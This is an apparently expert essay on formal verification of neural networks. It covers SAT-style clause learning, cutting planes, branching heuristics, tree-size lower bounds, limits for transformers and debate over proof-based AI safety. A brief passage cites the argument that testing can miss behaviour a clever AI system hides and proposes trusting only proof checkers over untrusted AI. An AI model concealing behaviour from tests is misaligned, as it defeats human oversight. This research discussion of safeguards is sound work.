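The property is y ≤ 0 for x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. The first bound, y ≤ 1, is too loose to prove it, so NeuralSAT guesses that q is off. Then y = −p − 1 is at most −1, so this case has no counterexample, and NeuralSAT learns the clause "q is on". That clause implies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so the input of p is at least 0.5 and p is on too. With both neurons on, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which never exceeds −0.5, so the property holds after one guess. In a network this small, learning the clause has the same effect as trying the case where q is on.

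To test the method on harder queries, Duong and colleagues generated robustness queries for CIFAR-10 classifiers with 9,000 to 49,000 neurons and discarded those that existing tools settled within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT settled 58 of the remaining 60 within half an hour each, and 20 fewer without restarts. Restarts lowered the median number of guesses by only 9%, so they probably helped mainly on runs that began with poor splits.

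This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because NeuralSAT kept learning clauses in both versions. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would be little better than trying another random seed, but they didn't test this.

They also report that on the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, learned clauses had 16 literals on average, so each could rule out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ activation patterns. This is weak evidence that learning helps, because that is only one in 65,536 of all the patterns, and ordinary branch and bound rules out the same number whenever it closes a subproblem after 16 splits.

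### Cutting planes from closed subproblems

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea from integer programming, the cutting plane, in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that tightens the relaxation. Their method, BICCOS, adds cuts that every counterexample must satisfy.

Suppose the solver has shown that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 both off. Any counterexample must then satisfy the cut z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, where each z is 1 if its neuron is on and 0 if it is off. In the relaxed problem, each z can be any number from 0 to 1, so the cut excludes a relaxed solution with z₁ = z₃ = 0.3 even if the solver has split on neither neuron. A cut can therefore improve the bounds before any split, whereas a clause forces no assignment until all but one of its literals are false.

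However, this cut is useless in the tree that produced it, because every other subproblem there already has neuron 1 or neuron 3 on and so satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that improved the bound least and recomputing the bound without them. If the new bound still proves the property with only neuron 3 fixed off, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which also helps where neuron 1 is on.

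BICCOS can also merge cuts. For example, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ ≤ z₂ together give z₁ = 0, as in resolution. BICCOS explores the tree level by level because subproblems near the root give cuts with few neurons. Unshortened cuts are useless, which may explain why restarts matter so much to NeuralSAT, since a clause that repeats a whole branch can still prune a tree with a different order of splits.

The table gives the percentage of queries that Zhou and colleagues proved with each kind of cut. The last column is an upper limit on the percentage any verifier could prove.

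| Benchmark | No cuts | Cuts from an integer programming solver | BICCOS cuts | Automatic choice of methods | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (CNN-A-Adv) | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (CNN-A-Mix) | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (CNN-B-Adv) | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

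The cuts close the whole gap on the digits network but only about an eighth of it on CIFAR-100, where they raise the number of proofs from 119 to 125 out of a possible 168. On oval22, a benchmark of smaller networks, generic cuts from an integer programming solver raised the share proved from 66.7% to 83.3%, while BICCOS raised it to 73.3%. The integer programming solver can't produce useful cuts for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which have 14 to 32 million parameters.

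Zhou and colleagues credit part of the improvement to a preliminary search that builds several shallow trees and shares cuts among them. In their ablation, adding this search to the basic method never improved results by more than half a percentage point, and it made them worse on four of the ten benchmarks. They didn't test BICCOS without the shortening step.

Conflicts can also help across queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses conflicts learned in one query to answer related ones. This is sound if, for instance, the new input box lies inside the old one and the property is the same. If no counterexample in the larger box has two given neurons both on, then none in the smaller box does either.

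### Choosing the next split

A CDCL solver usually branches on a variable that appeared in recent conflicts. That choice takes almost no computation, and the solver can correct a bad one with a learned clause. But a verifier must compute bounds for each subproblem, so it is worth spending more time on the choice.

BaBSR, a widely used heuristic, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) computes bounds for each of BaBSR's most promising candidates before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* describes FSB as a special case of lookahead and as the best heuristic in α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT, the verifier modelled most closely on CDCL, also uses FSB instead of CDCL's guessing rule. Marabou's pseudo-impact heuristic is closer to SAT practice because it scores each neuron by the effect of earlier splits on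 it.

Researchers have also trained models to choose the splits. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) used a graph neural network. In 2025, Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning in Marabou. Their policy takes as input each neuron's bounds, its scores under the standard heuristics and the depth of the search, and picks a neuron to split and the state to try first. It is first trained to imitate the standard heuristics and then learns from its own runs.

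The policy receives a penalty for each split, equal to the number of splits below it divided by the size of the full tree over the remaining neurons. Near the root, the penalty is very small for good and bad splits alike. With 40 neurons left, a subtree of 100 splits gives a penalty of about 10⁻¹⁰ and one of 10,000 splits about 10⁻⁸. The policy can therefore learn to tell good splits from bad ones mainly where few neurons remain.

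Swisa and Katz trained one policy on about 5% of the 180 standard ACAS Xu queries and another on about 5% of 3,000 robustness queries on a single ACAS Xu network. Each policy took about two hours to train. On the remaining queries, the policies solved more instances than Marabou's fixed heuristics and cut the average time by 5.88% to 56.20%. The largest reduction slightly more than doubled the speed, on networks with 300 ReLUs. On the robustness queries, the policy needed slightly more iterations than the polarity heuristic, which favours neurons whose range is balanced around zero.

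The order in which a verifier visits subproblems matters less than it does in SAT. Zhou and colleagues point out that standard branch and bound has the same number of leaves in any order, because it doesn't use information from one subproblem to solve another. Order starts to matter once a solver adds clauses or cuts.

### Why the leading verifiers are not CDCL solvers

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that the eight highest-placed tools, including NeuralSAT in fourth place, all ran on machines with a graphics processor. Bound propagation suits this hardware because the processor can bound many independent subproblems at once. CDCL is harder to run in parallel because each conflict should influence the next guess.

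The ranking compares whole tools, so it can't show how useful clause learning is. α,β-CROWN had been developed for years, and its developers tuned about ten settings per benchmark in 2022, according to Duong and colleagues, who tuned none for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 of the hard queries without clause learning, and NeuralSAT solved 58 with it. α,β-CROWN has since added BICCOS, so the leading tool now learns from closed subproblems too. The ranking does show that a verifier can lead the field without a CDCL search at its core, which hardly any solver for industrial SAT formulas could do.

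### What each side has that the other lacks

| | Industrial SAT formulas | ReLU verification queries |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Sparse, with clear communities | Dense or convolutional, with no measured equivalent |
| Information from a dead end | A clause, found by tracing back unit propagation | A bound to which many neurons contribute |
| Linear relaxation | Uninformative before any guesses | Often enough for a proof |
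| Search for a solution | Guessing true and false | Following a gradient |
| Control over the instance | Little | Training can make it easier |
| Test instances | Several decades of varied formulas | A yearly competition since 2020 |

Linear relaxation is less useful for SAT than for verifying trained networks. It lets the variables of a SAT formula take any value from 0 to 1 and requires only that the literals of each clause add up to at least 1. Setting every variable to 1/2 then satisfies every clause with two or more literals, as it did in the faulty 2017 proof, so the relaxation can't refute a formula that has no one-literal clauses. On trained networks, bounds prove many properties without any splitting.

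Gradients help find counterexamples when a property is violated, and even NeuralSAT runs an attack before it starts its clause-learning search. SAT solvers have no equally direct guide, because flipping a variable changes clauses abruptly.

Developers can also make verification easier by retraining a network that is too hard to verify. By contrast, an engineer checking a chip can choose how to encode the design, but the design largely determines how hard the formula is to solve. Albarghouthi lists better solvers and networks that are easier to verify as the two routes to scaling up verification.

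However, verifiers rarely get conflicts as compact as those a CDCL solver traces through its clauses. A verifier closes a subproblem when a sum of many contributions rises above zero. BICCOS has to test which splits were unnecessary, and each test requires another round of bounding.

Test queries for verification are also scarce. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, found that researchers typically tested a method on a few benchmarks, often made for that purpose. They ran verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. No verifier was best throughout, and the strongest ones solved different queries. SAT solvers complement each other in the same way, which is why running several of them together works well. But all 79 networks classify handwritten digits or small photographs,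 so the results can't show how well verifiers would perform on problems as varied as those given to SAT solvers.

### Lower bounds on branch-and-bound trees

Verifiers usually split on one neuron at a time, which corresponds to simple branching in integer programming. General branching can also split on a sum, for example with "at most three of these variables are 1" in one branch and "at least four are" in the other. *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021) lists integer programs that need exponentially large trees with simple branching but only polynomial-size trees with general branching.

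Nobody appears to have published such a bound specifically for ReLU queries, but a classic integer program, due to Jeroslow in 1974, translates easily. Take an odd number n of inputs between 0 and 1, let S be their sum, and let the network compute

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)] − ReLU(S − n/2) − ReLU(n/2 − S).

As in the 3-SAT network, the first part reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The last two ReLUs subtract the distance between S and n/2. Because n is odd, zeros and ones can't add up to n/2, so the property y < n/2 holds. In fact y never exceeds (n − 1)/2.

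Suppose a solver bounds each subproblem with a linear program that has the usual straight lines around each unstable ReLU. Once the pair for xᵢ is split, it can contribute its full 1/2 only when xᵢ is 0 or 1, depending on the branch. An unsplit pair can contribute 1/2 at any value of its input. The bound therefore stays at n/2 as long as the unsplit inputs can bring S to n/2. They can do this until the splits have sent more than half of the n inputs to the same side. Every branch therefore needs at least (n + 1)/2 splits, so the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. For n = 99, the network has 200 ReLUs and the tree has at least 2⁵⁰ leaves, about 10¹⁵.

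Learning clauses from these dead ends doesn't help. Each one involves at least (n + 1)/2 inputs, so a clause rules out at most one in 2^((n+1)/2) of the ways to assign the inputs to the two sides, and the solver needs at least 2^((n+1)/2) clauses to rule out all of them. As with the pigeonhole formulas, though, the query is easy to settle by counting. A single split on the sum of the on/off variables is enough. Either at most (n − 1)/2 of the neurons ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2) are on, or at least (n + 1)/2 are, and in both cases the linear program with on/off variables gives y ≤ n/2 − 1/4.

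Even with general branching, some integer programs require branch-and-bound trees of exponential size. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021) constructed a packing problem, a set cover problem and a travelling salesman problem with this property. They also proved an exponential lower bound for an integer program based on the cross-polytope, which still holds when Gaussian noise is added to the coefficients. Whether these results carry over to ReLU queries remains to be worked out. They also don't describe trained networks, whose trees are often small.

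### Two readings of the comparison

On the optimistic reading, neural network verification is where SAT solving was decades ago. CDCL dates from 1996, while the verification competition began only in 2020. Methods that learn from closed subproblems already help. The best evidence comes from the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, where the automatic version of BICCOS raised the share of instances proved from 47.5% to 54.5% with the same branching rule and underlying solver. Reusing conflicts across queries and splitting on sums are largely unexplored, and either could bring further gains.

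On a sceptical reading, clause learning works in SAT because industrial formulas have short proofs made of small, reusable facts, and nobody has shown that the same holds for networks. The best evidence for this reading is CIFAR-100, where BICCOS still left 43 of the 168 candidate queries without a proof. Its gains there are a few percentage points, as one would expect from an improved bound, and are much smaller than the gains CDCL brought to SAT.

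The sceptical reading is better supported so far. Verifiers are fast mainly because of attacks, informative relaxations and suitable training, none of which depends on the analogy with SAT. The evidence against learning is weaker than the evidence for these three, because neither NeuralSAT's developers nor Zhou and colleagues published a test that turns off only clause learning or only cut shortening. If a verifier could no longer solve most of its hard queries without learned clauses, that would be a good reason to revise this judgement.

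## Does success on small networks say anything about frontier models?

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable AI models of its time, today usually a transformer language model. Open-weight frontier models reached about a trillion parameters in 2025 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. That is about 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, which has 138 million. In the results of the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, difficulty doesn't rise in step with the number of parameters. If it did, more hardware and a few more years might close the gap.

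| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN left 77 queries unsettled on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and none on a network more than a thousand times as large. The proposers also chose how hard each set of queries would be, so the table can't give a rate at which difficulty grows with size.

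### What the largest verified cases gave up

VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014. In the smallest of its 18 queries, one pixel value could change, and in the largest, all 150,528 could. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties within time limits averaging 20 minutes. Vibecheck proved 16, PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each, and no other tool settled any.

The network has about 13.5 million ReLUs, but a query about one pixel involves few of them at first. The first layer's filters cover 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons, and the rest stay fixed. The affected area grows in later layers, but by then the change is often diluted.

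When every value may change, this protection no longer applies, and the difficulty of the query depends on the size of the change. If the changes are small enough, almost every neuron is stable in a network of any size. Ladner and colleagues report how many values may change in their queries but not how far each may move, so the 18 proofs don't show how robust VGG16 is.

The two vision transformers are closer to a language model in design, but they have only two and three layers. They cut a small photograph into 4 or 16 patches, so attention, which compares the parts of the input with each other, has very few parts to compare. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proposers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed affine function once training ends.

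A tool called ACT reported that the property holds in all 200 vision-transformer queries, but this is weak evidence that the queries are easy. The benchmark's proposers had removed the queries for which an attack found a counterexample, so Ladner and colleagues caution that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also lost points for ten answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the queries, which is a safer figure.

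SafeNLP applies verification to only part of a language-processing system. It starts with sentences, such as questions to a medical chatbot, and generates variants with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each variant into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the smallest box around the embeddings is the set of allowed inputs. The verified network is a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that reads 30 of these numbers. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT.

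A "holds" answer therefore applies only to the box, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. A "violated" answer comes with a counterexample in the box, but that point may not be the embedding of any sentence. The 662 violations in 1,080 queries therefore don't show that 662 sentences have a rewording that the classifier gets wrong.

### Verification on several GPUs

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks, since bound propagation normally needs all the weights and intermediate coefficients on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split this data across two 48 GB GPUs, using techniques that AI developers use to train large models.

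Their first technique, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, stores the weights in pieces and reassembles each layer's weights just before using them. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and saved 34–39% of peak memory on wide networks.

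Splitting the weights helped little inside branch and bound, where it matters most. There, α-CROWN keeps a separate set of adjustable slopes for every subproblem it handles at once, and these can take far more memory than the weights. For a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes for 4,096 subproblems took about 1.5 GB. One of the competition's vision transformers has 0.3 MB of weights and needed about 1 GB of memory.

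By comparison, the weights of a trillion-parameter model in single precision fill 4,000 GB, or 84 such GPUs. AI companies have far more GPUs than that, so they could store the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name the slopes as the next thing to split, but have not split them yet.

They report one full verdict, a proof for a CIFAR-100 network with about 95 MB of weights. The solver proved the property before it needed to branch. Splitting the weights across GPUs did not save memory, because each GPU used slightly more than a single one would have. Splitting is useful engineering, but it does not change the time needed for the search.

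### How far verification of language models has got

Researchers have started to certify properties of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. Computing how all 50,257 possible tokens respond would be intractable, so the method analyses only some of them.

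The method relies on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 2.0, it produced no wrong certificates in 450 tests, 150 of them on GPT-2. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.0 lowered the share of cases certified at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Because the multiplier was chosen for passing some tests, the certificates are good evidence but not proofs like those the verifiers above aim for.

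Researchers often explain a language model with a replacement network, which imitates one layer and whose neurons have readable labels. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies single layers of GPT-2 and proves bounds on how far the replacement can differ from the original when someone swaps words for synonyms.

For each token, they take the embeddings of its synonyms and form the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. A full proof would propagate this set through every earlier layer. They instead form a hull around the values that perturbed sentences produce at each layer, because verifiers don't yet scale to the whole model. The certificate for layer 6 therefore covers that hull but does not guarantee that every synonym swap produces values inside it.

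Both the certified gap and the gap that attacks found grew in the later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Training the replacement network for verifiability cut the certified gap at layer 6 by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20.

ZonoGPT, a September 2026 preprint from NeuralSAT's developers, goes in the same direction. It works towards a way of representing sets of values for verifying large GPT models. But Kimi K2 is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2, and nobody appears to have published an exact, whole-network proof of a safety property even for GPT-2 over all prompts of ordinary length.

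### Bounds get looser with depth

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer computes y₁ + y₂. This equals 2x₁, so its true range is −2 to 2, but a method that keeps only the ranges of y₁ and y₂ gets −4 to 4, which is twice as wide. If each layer introduced another factor of two in this way, the computed range after 60 layers would be about 10¹⁸ times too wide.

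Better methods keep track of how y₁ and y₂ are related. CROWN expresses the result in terms of x₁ and x₂, which gives the exact answer in this example. A zonotope is a set made of a centre and several directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. It also gives the exact answer, because y₁ and y₂ share the same multipliers. But each unstable neuron adds an error, and later layers amplify it.

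Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect of discarding these dependencies in part of the network. Their tensor-parallel version used plain ranges inside each split section. On digit classifiers with two, four and six hidden layers, its lower bounds differed from CROWN's by about 0.00000006, 5.6 and 792. A difference of 792 would make almost any property impossible to prove. CROWN itself degrades more slowly, but little can be inferred about deeper networks from a good result at two layers.

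Larger input sets also make more neurons unstable, and language models have many neurons. GPT-2 has 36,864 hidden neurons outside its attention layers and computes new values for them at every token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a verifier would therefore have to bound about 37 million neuron values.

### Attention isn't piecewise linear

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because the network is affine once every neuron is fixed as on or off. This argument fails for transformers because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

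Products are also hard to bound tightly. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, their product can be anything from −1 to 1. But if y always equals x, the product is x², which lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that treats x and y as unrelated computes a range twice as wide as the true one.

The softmax adds a similar error. If two tokens have scores that can each be anything between −1 and 1, the weight on each token lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The weights always add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds them separately has to allow totals from 0.24 to 1.76.

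A verifier can still split the range of a score into smaller pieces and bound each piece. α,β-CROWN has an extension, GenBaB, for branching on functions other than ReLU. Every split tightens the bounds, but no finite number of splits removes all the error. Most current language models also use smooth functions where older networks used ReLU, so the same limit applies to their other layers.

### Prompts are discrete

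A prompt changes by whole tokens, while an image can change by a small amount. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 tokens.

These large numbers do not necessarily make verification hard. ACAS Xu networks also have up to about 10⁹⁰ activation patterns, but a single bound can cover an enormous number of them. A similar bound for prompts would need a small, simple set that contains many prompts.

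A natural choice of input region is the convex hull of the token embeddings. This may work for a handful of synonyms, but the hull of the whole vocabulary also contains points that no prompt can produce, such as the average of "yes" and "no". A property that holds for every real prompt may fail at such points, and the verifier would then reject it. Keeping the tokens discrete avoids this problem, but the solver then has to search through combinations of them, as a SAT solver does.

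### Complexity results for transformers

For ReLU networks, the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. The corresponding question for transformers is whether a given transformer accepts any input sequence. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that this question is undecidable for the kind of transformers theorists usually study, which compute with unlimited precision and read inputs of any length.

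This is because an input can be long enough to record a computation of any length. The proof uses a tiling puzzle, where the input lists the tiles and attention checks that neighbouring tiles match. The transformer accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no algorithm can decide that for every puzzle.

Real models compute with limited precision. For transformers with fixed-width arithmetic, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem becomes decidable but can still be hard for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

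Real models also limit the length of the prompt. If that limit counts towards the size of the query, a bad prompt is a short certificate, because running the model once checks it. The search for a bad prompt is then in NP, as the search for a counterexample is for ReLU networks. The worst-case theory therefore doesn't put a language model with a bounded prompt in a harder class than an image classifier. Complexity classes also don't determine how long any single network, including a language model, would take to verify. Frontier models are harder in practice because the bounds computed for them are looser and their input sets are much less convenient.

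### Two cost curves

Suppose a verifier's time depends only on x, the number of neurons in thousands. Under one invented formula, a query takes x² seconds, and under another it takes 2ˣ seconds.

| Neurons | x² seconds | 2ˣ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 3,000 | 9 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 4,000 | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 40,000 | 27 minutes | 35,000 years |
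| 1,000,000 | 12 days | about 10³⁰¹ seconds |

Testing only networks with 2,000 to 4,000 neurons would not reveal which formula was right, because a one-second difference at 3,000 neurons would be hidden by the variation between queries. Yet verifying a network with a million neurons is feasible under only one of the formulas.

Real data have a further problem, because solvers have time limits and the queries that reach them have no recorded solving time. These queries are the ones that would show a steep curve, so if researchers drop them or record the time limit instead, the curve looks flatter than it is.

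Verification time also depends on training. Xiao and colleagues showed with digit classifiers that training can change it by a factor of thousands for networks of the same size. So a frontier model trained to be verifiable might be easier to verify than the second formula suggests. But such training also reduced accuracy, especially on CIFAR-10, and companies that compete on capability are unlikely to accept a large drop.

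### What property would anyone verify?

For image classifiers, people can write down local robustness. It's a modest property, but it is clear.

For a language model, the closest equivalent is that replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the next token. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's prediction changed for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word. Some of these changes are probably right, since synonyms often differ a little in meaning, so a developer would learn almost nothing about safety from a "violated" answer.

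People care about a different kind of property, such as "the model never helps anyone make a biological weapon". Verifying this requires a definition of which outputs count as help. A list of forbidden sentences would miss every rewording. A second neural network could judge the outputs, and a verifier could in principle analyse the two networks together, but the proof would only show that the second network accepts every output. It would not rule out harmful outputs that the second network fails to detect, such as a recipe written in verse.

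Language models also generate many tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. A 500-token answer requires 500 runs of the model, so the verifier would have to bound all of them in sequence. If the model uses tools, their outputs also enter the input, and the proof needs an assumption about what the tools can return.

Narrower properties are easier to state. SafeNLP suggests using verified classifiers as filters in front of a larger model. This seems sensible, and today's verifiers can handle classifiers of this size, but the classifier's embeddings and the larger model would remain unverified.

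### The case for proofs about advanced AI

Some researchers nevertheless think that proof will be essential for very capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems*, subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI", that testing can miss behaviour a clever system hides, whereas no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible.

Their argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. People could use an untrusted AI system to search for the proof, and trust only the short program that checks it. A computer could run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a given specification, an idea known as proof-carrying code.

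Tegmark and Omohundro propose a plan that mostly avoids verifying the weights. AI systems would extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove properties of the code. People would then run the code instead of the network.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework. Clark Barrett, one of its co-authors, also worked on Reluplex. In this framework, a guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The framework also allows weaker certificates, such as bounds on the probability of harm.

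An AI system might propose a controller for a power plant, and the verifier could check the controller without proving anything about every weight in the AI system. The computation needed would depend on the controller and the model of the plant, and would be the same whether the AI system is small or has a trillion parameters. The competition already includes queries of this type, such as whether small controllers are stable, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries in one such benchmark.

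People have also verified substantial programs. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C code at the core of an operating system, meets its specification. That took them roughly 20 person-years, and much of the case for proofs rests on the hope that AI will greatly reduce the labour.

### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson (2024) makes the most direct case against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He points out that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. Engineers can model a bridge quite well, but nobody can model how a new pathogen would spread through human bodies and societies in enough detail to prove that a given DNA sequence is harmless.

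He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions such models need, or that a proof about a physical machine could be relied on wherever the machine is sent. Someone could replace a part in a certified server, so people would still have to inspect it.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate some of this. A cautious world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include every outcome that experts consider possible, and the guarantee then holds if the true outcome is among them. The system can also be monitored while it runs, so that a simpler backup takes over when events depart from the model. This works well for a power plant controller, but less well where a cautious model would have to allow nearly everything, because nothing useful can be proved about such a model.

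Dickson also expects that AI won't make formal verification much easier until it is too late to matter. Vibecheck is slight evidence against this, since it shows that AI can help people build a good verifier in two months. But Dickson's main objection is about the models and specifications that people give these tools.

That objection seems right for a large class of harms and wrong for another. "This program never opens a network connection" is a precise property, and a proof of it is valuable however clever the AI system that wrote the program. "This answer won't help a malicious reader" has no comparably precise definition. Whether proofs can make advanced AI safe therefore depends on how many of the ways it could cause harm involve something people can specify, such as a program, a permission or a machine command, rather than, say, a chatbot's harmful advice in plain English.

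### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Other researchers do want proofs about weights, and hope to keep them short by working out how the network computes its answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, and wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

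The simplest strategy is to run the model on every possible input. A model that takes four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running them all gives the exact accuracy, but doing the same for 1,000-token prompts would take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ runs.

Shorter proofs make use of how these transformers work. The transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to into the output, so a proof can group the inputs by their largest number, their last number and the largest of the remaining ones, and check the worst case in each group. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, groups. The bound is weaker because the worst case in a group may be worse than most of the inputs in it.

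Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network's mechanism, and that a more accurate account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. Such a proof therefore also tests an explanation, because an explanation that leaves out something important will give a poor bound.

Follow-up work has covered other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects. They used their explanation of these networks to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, faster than running all 14,400 inputs. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number. They sought bounds on a ReLU layer that can be computed in time proportional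 to the layer's number of parameters.

All of these tasks have a known right answer and a simple algorithm that people could have written. For most of what a language model does, nobody has either. Even for the small transformers, Gross and colleagues identify a serious obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. Part of every weight matrix looks like noise that the explanation doesn't cover, and a proof has to assume that this noise has the worst possible effect.

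Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms can each shift an output by up to 0.01. The worst case is a total shift of 100, but if the terms' signs are unrelated, the typical shift is about 1. A model with a margin of 10 would then almost always be right, but a proof that bounds the terms one by one could not show this.

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) suggest giving up worst-case guarantees in such situations. They study arguments that make estimates by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise and revises the estimate. Such an argument might give a good estimate for a network far too large to prove anything about. But it would not rule out the rare input on which all the errors reinforce each other, and an attacker would look for that input.
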